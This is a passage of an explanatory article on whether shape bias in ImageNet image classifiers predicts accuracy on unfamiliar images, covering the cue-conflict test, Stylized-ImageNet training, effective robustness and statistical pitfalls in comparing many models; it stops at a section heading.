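# Does shape bias predict how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar images? Evidence from large model comparisons

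## Shape bias and the claim that it improves robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, which might include "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs covering 1,000 classes. Developers train a classifier on one part of the collection, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and then measure its accuracy on a validation set of 50,000 other photographs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Accuracy on the validation set is called clean accuracy because the images are unaltered.

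For most of the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image in successive layers. Early layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers respond to larger arrangements of them. The usual reference model is ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers. Its original version has a clean top-1 accuracy of about 76%.

That figure applies to photographs selected by the same process as the training photographs. When test images differ systematically from the training images, researchers call the difference distribution shift and the accuracy on those images out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. OOD accuracy is usually lower, often by a lot. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran a standard ResNet-50 on several test sets under identical conditions. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the validation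 set to 63.1% on newer photographs that other researchers had gathered by the original method, 41.1% on validation images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and 24.1% on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object, though people have no comparable trouble recognizing drawings.

One explanation for the gap concerns the visual cues used to identify objects. A photograph of a cat shows both the animal's shape, meaning its outline and inner contours, and its fur. The fur is texture, a pattern whose statistics stay roughly the same from one patch of the surface to the next. Either cue may be enough to identify the cat, but a classifier that depends on fur has little evidence left once noise covers the fur or an artist leaves it out. Testing this explanation requires a way to tell which cue a classifier follows.

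### The cue-conflict test

The term "shape bias" comes from developmental psychology. From about the age of two, children who learn a new word for a solid object extend it to other objects of the same shape rather than to objects of the same size, colour or texture (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*). *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test that brought the term into the study of image classifiers. Later work usually dates the paper to 2019, when it was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

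Geirhos and colleagues first turned photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings, and found that CNNs recognised these far less often than people did. This result was ambiguous, because a CNN might fail on an edge drawing either because it depends on texture or because the drawing is unlike anything in its training data, which is a form of distribution shift. They therefore built images that look more like photographs, in which the shape matches one class and the texture another.

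The test uses 16 broad classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, knife, bottle and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 shape pictures, ten per class, each showing a single object on a white background, and 48 texture pictures, three per class. The animal textures are close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects such as bottles have no distinctive surface, so for these they used pictures crowded with the object. They kept a source picture only if all four CNNs in the study (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified it correctly, so that if a network failed to name a cue in the combined image, it was not because it couldn't recognise the original.

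Geirhos and colleagues then combined the pictures by style transfer, which produces an image with the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of another. Combining a cat with elephant skin gives a cat-shaped figure, with grey wrinkles covering both the figure and the background. The sources allow 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations, too many for a person to judge in one sitting. Geirhos and colleagues made exactly five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 images. In 80 of these, shape and texture belong to the same class (a bicycle with bicycle texture), so they cannot be used to measure a preference for either. The analysis excludes them, leaving 1,200 images with a true conflict.

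An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 output classes and the test has 16, so the classifier's outputs must be mapped to the test's classes. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories, to assign fine classes to broad ones, so that "tabby cat" falls under "cat". According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the evaluator averages the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes under each broad class (Indian elephant and African elephant under "elephant", for example), ignores the many ImageNet classes that fall under none of the 16, and takes the broad class with the highest average as the decision.

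Each decision on a conflict image then matches the shape class, the texture class, or neither. Shape bias is the proportion of shape decisions among those that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a classifier names the shape class on 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture class on 540, and some other class on the other 480. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 540) = 0.25, which leaves out the 480 answers that matched neither shape nor texture. A score of 0 would mean that all the answers matching either class followed texture, and a score of 1 that they all followed shape. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Later critics, including Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, doubt that the score measures reliance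 on shape at all.

Ten people took the same test in a laboratory for comparison. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture, and the observers were told there was no right answer. When their choice matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Another ten people were told to ignore the shapes and report the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

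The networks mostly followed texture instead. ResNet-50 followed shape in 22.1% of its matching decisions, VGG-16 in 17.2%, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured a shape bias of 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50, and most later results fall between that and the human value of 0.96. AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks and the least accurate on ImageNet, came closest to people. Four networks are too few to prove anything, but this is an early hint that shape bias and accuracy need not rise together.

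Geirhos and colleagues also found the preference for texture in three networks besides these four: a much deeper one, a very compact one, and one trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. They also tried a cruder way of making shape and texture conflict, cutting the silhouette of one object out of the texture of another. The CNNs leaned less strongly towards texture in this test, though the researchers thought these images were harder to interpret.

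### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet correctly, then training them on images whose texture is useless for classification should make them rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues built such a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the surface of every ImageNet picture with the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, while keeping the picture's label. Two lemurs rendered in different styles share their contours and little else. The researchers used a different, faster style-transfer algorithm from the one that produced the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning one algorithm's artifacts.

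They checked that the procedure removed the texture cue by testing BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can combine evidence only within small patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet using local detail alone, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized images after training on them, compared with 16.4% after training on ordinary ImageNet. Transfer was much better from stylized to ordinary images. The network trained on stylized images scored 82.6% top-5 on ordinary ImageNet, where the standard network scores 92.9%.

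Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The architecture did not change, so the network's design alone cannot explain its original preference for texture.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the networks had become more accurate and more robust, and they added two training schemes. The first trains a network on ordinary and stylized images together. The second then trains that network further on ordinary ImageNet alone, a step called fine-tuning. All the stylized schemes started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from scratch.

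They measured robustness with a series of distortions at increasing strength, such as noise, reduced contrast and filters that remove fine or coarse detail, and with ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of 15 corruptions. The ImageNet-C score is the mean corruption error, which is the network's error rate relative to AlexNet's on the same corruptions, averaged over all of them. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, along with object detection on Pascal VOC, in which the network has to locate objects as well as name them (higher is better).

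| Training data | Shape bias | Clean top-1 accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error | Pascal VOC detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.13 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.18 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both together | not reported | 74.59 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | not reported | 76.72 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The network with mixed training improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions, though its training data contained none of them. Mixed training followed by fine-tuning produced a network that was slightly more accurate than the standard one on clean images and better at detection. Geirhos and colleagues found that the larger ResNet-152 also improved on both after the same training, with clean accuracy rising from 78.31% to 78.87%. On a second detection data set, the ResNet-50 score rose from 52.3 to 55.2.

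The network in the second row of the table is the only stylized network with a reported shape bias, and its bias came closest to that of people. It lost 16 points of clean accuracy and did not improve on average on ImageNet-C, though its results varied widely by corruption. Its error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 on Gaussian noise and from 71.4 to 63.6 on reduced contrast, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 on defocus blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 on JPEG compression. In the separate series of distortions, it did better than the standard network on almost everything and approached human performance, with blur again the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, and that training on them may have left the network dependent on sharp edges.

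### From one training recipe to a general hypothesis

Direct evidence supports three claims in this work. Standard ImageNet CNNs favour texture on the cue-conflict images, and changing the training data can reverse that preference. Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images also makes it more robust to many kinds of synthetic damage, with a small loss of clean accuracy, or none after fine-tuning.

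The paper's subtitle, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", goes further by attributing the improvement to shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture while an object's shape survives, so a classifier that relies on shape should be robust to such distortions. They thought the same reasoning might explain why people cope with distorted images so well.

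The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate shape bias. Stylized training also exposes the network to far more varied colours and surfaces, which might produce robustness by itself, with the higher shape bias as a by-product. Later experiments with stylized training and related methods have tried to separate these explanations. Shape bias and robustness are also less closely related in the results than the subtitle implies. The best corruption score went to a network whose shape bias the paper does not report, and the network with a shape bias of 81% had an average corruption error no better than the standard model's. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that matching the standard model's corruption error is still an improvement in robustness, because this network had a clean accuracy of only 60%, compared with 76% for the standard model. Whether that reply succeeds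 depends on how the comparison should account for clean accuracy.

The hypothesis became influential because it is general. It applies to any shape-biased classifier, whatever produced the bias, and to robustness of any kind, although the original experiments tested only synthetic distortions. Testing a claim this broad requires many models and a wider range of shifted images.

### The test sets

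Studies of this question often use the same six test sets. The sets differ in how much of the objects' original texture they keep and in whether the distribution shift is natural, meaning that researchers collected different images, or synthetic, meaning that an algorithm altered existing ones.

ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs collected about a decade after the original ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. It is the mildest of the shifts, and Gavrikov and Keuper count it as in-distribution. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all hard for ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50's near-zero score therefore reflects how the images were selected and is weak evidence of how it performs on photographs in general.

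ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Some studies use the standard benchmark's 15 corruptions, while others, such as Gavrikov and Keuper, use an extended list of 19. Some report corruption error relative to AlexNet, where lower is better, and others report accuracy, where higher is better.

ImageNet-R (for "renditions") has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 classes, such as cartoons, paintings and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has more than 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Stylized-ImageNet also has a test set, made by restyling the validation images with paintings in the same way as the training images.

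| Test set | Kind of shift | Texture of the objects | ResNet-50 top-1 accuracy (%), from Gavrikov and Keuper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | none | intact | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | natural | intact | 63.1 |
| ImageNet-A | natural | intact | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-C | synthetic | damaged to varying degrees | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-R | natural | depends on the medium | 36.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | natural | absent from the drawings | 24.1 |
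| Stylized-ImageNet | synthetic | replaced with a painting's | 37.1 (16 classes) |

The last figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from a version of the test with only 16 possible answers, where random guessing would score about 6%. On the full list of 1,000 classes, Geirhos and colleagues found that the standard network scored only 16.4%, even by the lenient top-5 count.

Two of these sets remove the original texture by design. Stylized-ImageNet uses an algorithm designed to make texture uninformative, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches, which record contours and leave out most of the surface. ImageNet-R removes texture in part, since a painting or a plush toy keeps some features of the real surface and loses others. A positive relation between shape bias and accuracy on these three sets would be unsurprising, because a classifier that can't use shape has little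 information to go on. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A are a harder test of the general claim. Their photographs keep their texture, so the argument that textures are fragile gives no obvious reason why a preference for shape should help.

If shape bias improves robustness in general, models with higher shape bias should tend to have higher OOD accuracy. Researchers can test this on many existing classifiers by measuring each one's shape bias on the 1,200 conflict images and its accuracy on the shifted test sets.

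## What a correlation across many models can and cannot show

Such a comparison yields a correlation coefficient between -1 and 1. A value near 1 means that models with higher shape bias tend to have higher OOD accuracy, a value near -1 means that they tend to have lower OOD accuracy, and a value near 0 means that there is no consistent relation. Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how the models rank on the two measures, so a few extreme models cannot dominate the result.

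This correlation is hard to interpret mainly because clean accuracy predicts much of the difference in OOD accuracy between models. If more accurate models also tend to have higher shape bias, shape bias will correlate with OOD accuracy even if it does not improve robustness.

### How well clean accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. For each shifted test set, they plotted every model's clean accuracy against its OOD accuracy and fitted a line through 78 standard models, those trained on ImageNet without any technique aimed at robustness. The line's r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that clean accuracy accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet (photographs of objects in a variety of scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83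 on two sets of video frames. All the standard models lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but their clean accuracy predicted their ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost exactly.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the finding in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to recent neural networks. The r² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, 0.995 for 1,060 models on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs in ten classes), and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

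Both groups rescaled the accuracies before fitting a straight line, because a line through raw percentages would eventually go above 100%. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p / (1 - p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. Miller and colleagues used a similar function, the probit.

Accuracy on familiar images does not always have a linear relationship with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues found an r² of only 0.44 between accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images and accuracy on the same images with Gaussian noise added. On microscope images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance on that task) to 95%. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that the relationship bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models scored close to chance, while above that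 level each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

In a broader test, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data sets. On some pairs, accuracy on the shifted data rose with clean accuracy along a clear line. On others, models with nearly equal clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, all models failed on it, or the two accuracies showed no clear relation. Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on the shifted data fall systematically as clean accuracy rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together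 with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative.

Even on a single data set, how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images depends on the shift. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10 networks after removing 50% to 95% of their weights with three families of methods. Clean accuracy accounted for 89% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on brightened images, but only 10% to 47% on images with Gaussian noise. They concluded that no single measure, including clean accuracy, is always the best predictor.

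Most of these exceptions come from data other than ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on the shifted ImageNet test sets was almost perfectly correlated with clean accuracy, and research on shape bias mainly uses such test sets. Anyone who claims that shape bias predicts robustness therefore has to show that it predicts differences in robustness that clean accuracy does not.

### Effective robustness

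Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness for this purpose. It is the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness of model f = OOD accuracy of f - β(clean accuracy of f)

Here β(x) is the baseline, the OOD accuracy that the fitted line gives for a standard model with clean accuracy x. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Taori and colleagues illustrated the need for this measure with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher. But if the baseline were clean accuracy minus 20 points (an invented figure), the second model's effective robustness would be 76 - 70 = 6 points, compared with 75 - 60 = 15 points for the first.

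High effective robustness does not guarantee high OOD accuracy, because a training technique can lower clean accuracy so much that the model is less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training, which trains models on images altered by small changes chosen to cause errors. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for this difference in accuracy on shifted images between a model trained with a technique and the same model trained without it. They argue that a useful technique must improve both effective and relative robustness.

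Test sets also differ in how far models depart from the baseline. On ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues found that the most robust of the accurate models were about two points above it. On ImageNet-R, one model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the baseline and one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above. This leaves much more variation for shape bias to explain on ImageNet-R.

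The baseline makes sense only if clean accuracy means the same thing for all the models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) demonstrates the problem with ImageNet classifiers and versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. These CLIP models were trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. They seemed to have greater effective robustness when the clean test images came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers did when the clean test images came from YFCC. Each group had lower clean accuracy on images from the other group's training source, so the baseline predicted lower accuracy for that group on unfamiliar images.

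### Why a ratio is a weaker control

Some studies divide OOD accuracy by clean accuracy instead of subtracting a baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used this ratio to compare 326 models. The ratio needs no fitted line and can be read naturally as the share of its accuracy a model keeps under the shift. It removes the influence of clean accuracy only if OOD accuracy is proportional to clean accuracy.

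Suppose instead that every standard model loses 20 points. A model with 70% clean accuracy scores 50% on the shifted images, and one with 85% scores 65%. Both lie on the trend, so both have an effective robustness of zero. Their ratios of shifted to clean accuracy are 50/70 = 0.71 and 65/85 = 0.76, which makes the more accurate model look more robust. Any property that rises with clean accuracy, as shape bias might, would then correlate with the ratio too. Hesse and colleagues found that their ratio was still positively correlated with clean accuracy across the 326 models.

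A cutoff on the ratio has the same weakness. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), an anonymous workshop submission, counts a classifier as robust only if its clean accuracy is high and it keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. If every model lost exactly 8 points, only those with clean accuracy of 80% or more would keep at least 90% of it.

The two measures sometimes share a name. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for the ratio and warns that the two definitions can disagree when models differ in clean accuracy. The definitions rank models identically when clean accuracy is equal, so the choice between them matters most in collections that mix weak and strong models.

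### Partial correlation

A partial correlation applies the same idea to a whole collection of models. It measures how two quantities relate after removing the part of each that a third predicts. Here, one fits a line predicting shape bias from clean accuracy and another predicting OOD accuracy from clean accuracy, then correlates the errors of the two lines, called residuals. A positive result means that models with more shape bias than their clean accuracy predicts also tend to have higher OOD accuracy than it predicts.

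With straight-line fits, the three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate the answer. Write S for shape bias, O for OOD accuracy and C for clean accuracy, and r(S,O) for the correlation between S and O:

partial correlation of S and O given C = [r(S,O) - r(S,C) × r(C,O)] / √[(1 - r(S,C)²) × (1 - r(C,O)²)]

The same formula works for rank correlations. In an invented example, shape bias correlates 0.45 with clean accuracy, and clean accuracy correlates 0.80 with OOD accuracy. If shape bias and OOD accuracy were linked only through clean accuracy, their correlation would be 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. The formula's denominator is √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.80²)), or about 0.54.

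| Raw correlation of shape bias and OOD accuracy (invented) | Partial correlation given clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.20 | -0.30 |

Once clean accuracy is accounted for, a raw correlation of 0.36 is thus no evidence for shape bias, and one of 0.20 is evidence against it. Correlating shape bias with effective robustness gives a similar but slightly smaller figure, because it removes the effect of clean accuracy from robustness but not from shape bias. In the first row, that figure would be 0.23 if the baseline is a straight line fitted to the same models.

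The formula also shows that the raw correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-V2 accuracy adds little to the correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy. Clean and ImageNet-V2 accuracy have an r² of 0.996, which means a correlation of 0.998. If shape bias has a correlation of 0.45 with clean accuracy, its correlation with ImageNet-V2 accuracy must lie between about 0.39 and 0.51, whatever effect shape bias has.

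Wenzel and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to other proposed measures of robustness, such as accuracy on corrupted or adversarially altered images. Several correlated well with OOD accuracy, but none added much to the prediction after adjustment for clean accuracy. The study did not test shape bias, but its result is a reason to expect that many apparent predictors will also add little after this adjustment.

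A partial correlation of zero between shape bias and OOD accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, does not show that shape bias has no effect. Shape bias might improve OOD accuracy by improving clean accuracy, and controlling for clean accuracy would remove that benefit along with the confounding. The original hypothesis did claim gains in both accuracy and robustness. The result can also change from one test to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then examined whether performance on one shifted test correlated with performance on another after controlling for performance on the familiar test. For the same pair of shifted tests, the partial correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another. A partial correlation on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore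 weak evidence about ImageNet-A.

### How grouping can create, hide or reverse a trend

Models differ in more than clean accuracy. A typical collection includes both CNNs and vision transformers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. The table shows three invented situations for the same six models.

| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy (%), trend created | OOD accuracy (%), trend hidden | OOD accuracy (%), trend reversed |
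|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN 1 | 0.20 | 40 | 47 | 46 |
| CNN 2 | 0.25 | 42 | 50 | 43 |
| CNN 3 | 0.30 | 40 | 53 | 40 |
| Transformer 1 | 0.40 | 60 | 45 | 62 |
| Transformer 2 | 0.45 | 62 | 48 | 59 |
| Transformer 3 | 0.50 | 60 | 51 | 56 |
| **Correlation within each family** | | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| **Correlation across all six** | | 0.92 | 0 | 0.77 |

In the "created" column, shape bias has no relation to OOD accuracy among the CNNs or among the transformers. The transformers score higher on both, which produces a combined correlation of 0.92. In the "hidden" column, accuracy rises with shape bias in each family, but the transformers are less accurate at any given shape bias, and the two effects cancel in the combined correlation. In the "reversed" column, accuracy falls as shape bias rises in each family, yet the combined correlation is strongly positive. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.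 Training data can divide a collection of models into groups in the same way as architecture.

Teney and colleagues documented a real case with the tissue images. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They repeated the retraining with ten different seeds, for 1,000 classifiers in all. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. This trade-off disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers retrained for ten passes. In that plot, accuracy barely varied at the familiar hospitals but varied a lot at the new one. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because of their choice of models.

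*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that OOD detection, the related but separate task of flagging images that belong to none of a classifier's classes, improves with clean accuracy up to a baseline level and then declines slightly. A single correlation over all the models does not reveal this change.

Correlations within a family can also mislead. If transformers are more robust because they have more shape bias, comparing models only within each family discards that evidence. A single family may also span such a narrow range of shape bias that measurement noise hides any trend. But when the combined correlation disagrees with the correlations within families, the combined one cannot be used as evidence about shape bias until the difference between the families is explained.

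### What else varies in a model collection

Architecture is the most obvious other confounder, a factor that may influence both shape bias and OOD accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fitted a separate line for each architecture because architectures responded differently to the removal of weights. Some architectures lay on different lines under certain corruptions, and the differences were smaller when the researchers trained with altered copies of the images.

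The content of the training data matters as well. Taori and colleagues found that training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses the same kind of result to rule out training set size as the cause of CLIP's high effective robustness. By contrast, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that changing which images CLIP models are trained on raises or lowers their effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but barely changes it on a test set of realistic pictures. A model trained on many drawings might well have both a higher shape bias and a higher score on sketches, without the shape bias causing the score.

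The training recipe can change results even when the architecture is the same. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard models with versions trained under a newer recipe that uses a different objective, stronger image alterations and a modern optimizer. With 600 passes through the data, average clean accuracy rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, but the ratio of OOD to clean accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Adjusting for clean accuracy would not remove a difference like this.

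Model collections contain many near-copies, such as several sizes of one network or several checkpoints from one laboratory. Of the 66 ImageNet models that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared, 33 were made from three CLIP networks by mixing their weights from before and after fine-tuning. Such models are not independent evidence, but the usual significance test treats them as if they were. With 326 independent models, a correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the conventional 5% level. If those models amounted to only 20 independent families, the correlation would have to reach about 0.44. A large family also pulls the result towards its own pattern, so two collections can give different correlations only because they include different numbers of each kind of model.

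### From correlation to cause

Even a correlation that remains after all these adjustments has several possible explanations. Shape bias may improve robustness. Some unmeasured property, such as variety in the training images, may raise both. Or a model may become robust for other reasons and rely on shape as a result. Adjustment accounts only for confounders that researchers have measured well.

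A correlation across models may not show how to improve them. Taori and colleagues found that, among their synthetic tests, accuracy on images with altered brightness or Gaussian blur was one of the better predictors of accuracy on newly collected photographs. Yet models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

Sometimes the available models make it impossible to separate possible explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* lists three models that met its standard on natural shifts. All three had learned from image-caption pairs, used at least 400 million training examples, had large networks and had trained long enough to become highly accurate. Since these four properties always occurred together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

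Researchers can avoid many of these problems by intervening, which means changing how a model is trained and comparing it with an otherwise identical model. But they can't set shape bias directly. They have to change the images or the training objective, and this changes other things too. Stylized training, for example, changed ResNet-50's clean accuracy as well as its shape bias. Adversarial training also raises shape bias, but it had other effects in the 11 models that Hesse and colleagues compared with standard versions. It lowered clean accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74, made accuracy less even across classes, and raised the share of accuracy that survives adversarial attack from 0.12 to 0.52. If such a model does better on sketches, any of these changes could be responsible.

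A stronger design raises shape bias through several unrelated interventions. If OOD accuracy rises each time, and rises more when shape bias does, shape bias becomes the most likely common factor. If OOD accuracy rises under one intervention but falls under another that raises shape bias just as much, the difference comes from something else the interventions change.

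## Surveys of mixed model collections

Training hundreds of networks for one experiment takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have mostly studied shape bias in networks that others had already trained and published. Three large surveys of this kind, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, followed an earlier comparison of a few architectures. Only the 2025 survey reports a correlation between shape bias and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

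In the earlier comparison, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that ImageNet architectures with higher clean accuracy had less texture bias. In *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023) object that this comparison covered very few networks, which were similar in design. They also note that, in the work of Hermann and colleagues, training a network for accuracy tends to raise its shape bias, but raising its shape bias does not necessarily make it more accurate. Both findings concern clean accuracy and bear on robustness only indirectly.

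### A comparison of 52 models with 90 people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 52 models that differ in architecture, training method and amount of training data. Twenty-four are standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. Eight are self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled images before a final layer learned the ImageNet classes. Five are adversarially trained, five are vision transformers, and six are large CNNs trained on 14 million images. The other four, including CLIP, learned from between 300 million and 940 million images each.

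The researchers tested these models on 17 sets of unfamiliar images. Five sets change what the object is made of or drawn with: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized images and the cue-conflict images. The other twelve distort photographs, for example by adding noise, lowering contrast, blurring or rotating. In every set, the task is to choose among the 16 broad classes of the original cue-conflict test. For comparison, 90 people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory, seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

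Geirhos and colleagues plot the shape bias of their models but don't correlate it with OOD accuracy. Their vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, and the larger ones also had higher OOD accuracy. This fits the hypothesis that shape bias predicts OOD accuracy, but the two architectures could differ in accuracy for other reasons.

The adversarially trained models fit it less well. All five are ResNet-50s, and they differ in the size of the perturbations that they met in training. Shape bias rose with every increase in perturbation size, and the most strongly trained networks had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models. Their average accuracy over the 17 sets did not rise with it:

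| Size of training perturbations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average OOD accuracy (%) | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 53.0 | 50.1 |

The rank correlation between shape bias and OOD accuracy in this series is -0.7. Five networks are too few for this to be statistically significant, but the strongest training clearly did harm. Geirhos and colleagues report that rotating the images by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

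The score even favours shape-biased models slightly, because the cue-conflict images are one of the 17 equally weighted sets. The shape class must be the one counted as correct, since people nearly always name the shape in these images and are rated more robust than the models on this set. A model that named the shape in 60% of the images instead of 20% would gain 40/17 = 2.4 points of average OOD accuracy from this set alone.

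The most accurate model on the shifted images was Noisy Student, a CNN trained on ImageNet and 300 million further images labeled by another network. It averaged 82.9%, well above the human average, although no model matched the human shape bias. A model can therefore reach high average accuracy on these 17 sets without relying on shape as much as people do. People still did better than the models on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. In the first four, the object's ordinary texture is missing or misleading, which fits the narrower hypothesis that relying on shape helps when texture is unavailable.

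Geirhos and colleagues attribute most of the gains in OOD accuracy to the amount of training data. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%, while a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images averaged 67.7%. They also fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicted OOD accuracy from architecture, training method, and whether the model was trained on more data than ImageNet. Only data size had a clear effect of its own (p is about 5 in a billion), and its effect differed between CNNs and transformers. The regression explained 58% of the variation in OOD accuracy. It did not include shape bias, so it cannot show whether shape bias would have explained some of the rest.

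### Shape bias and clean accuracy in 624 models

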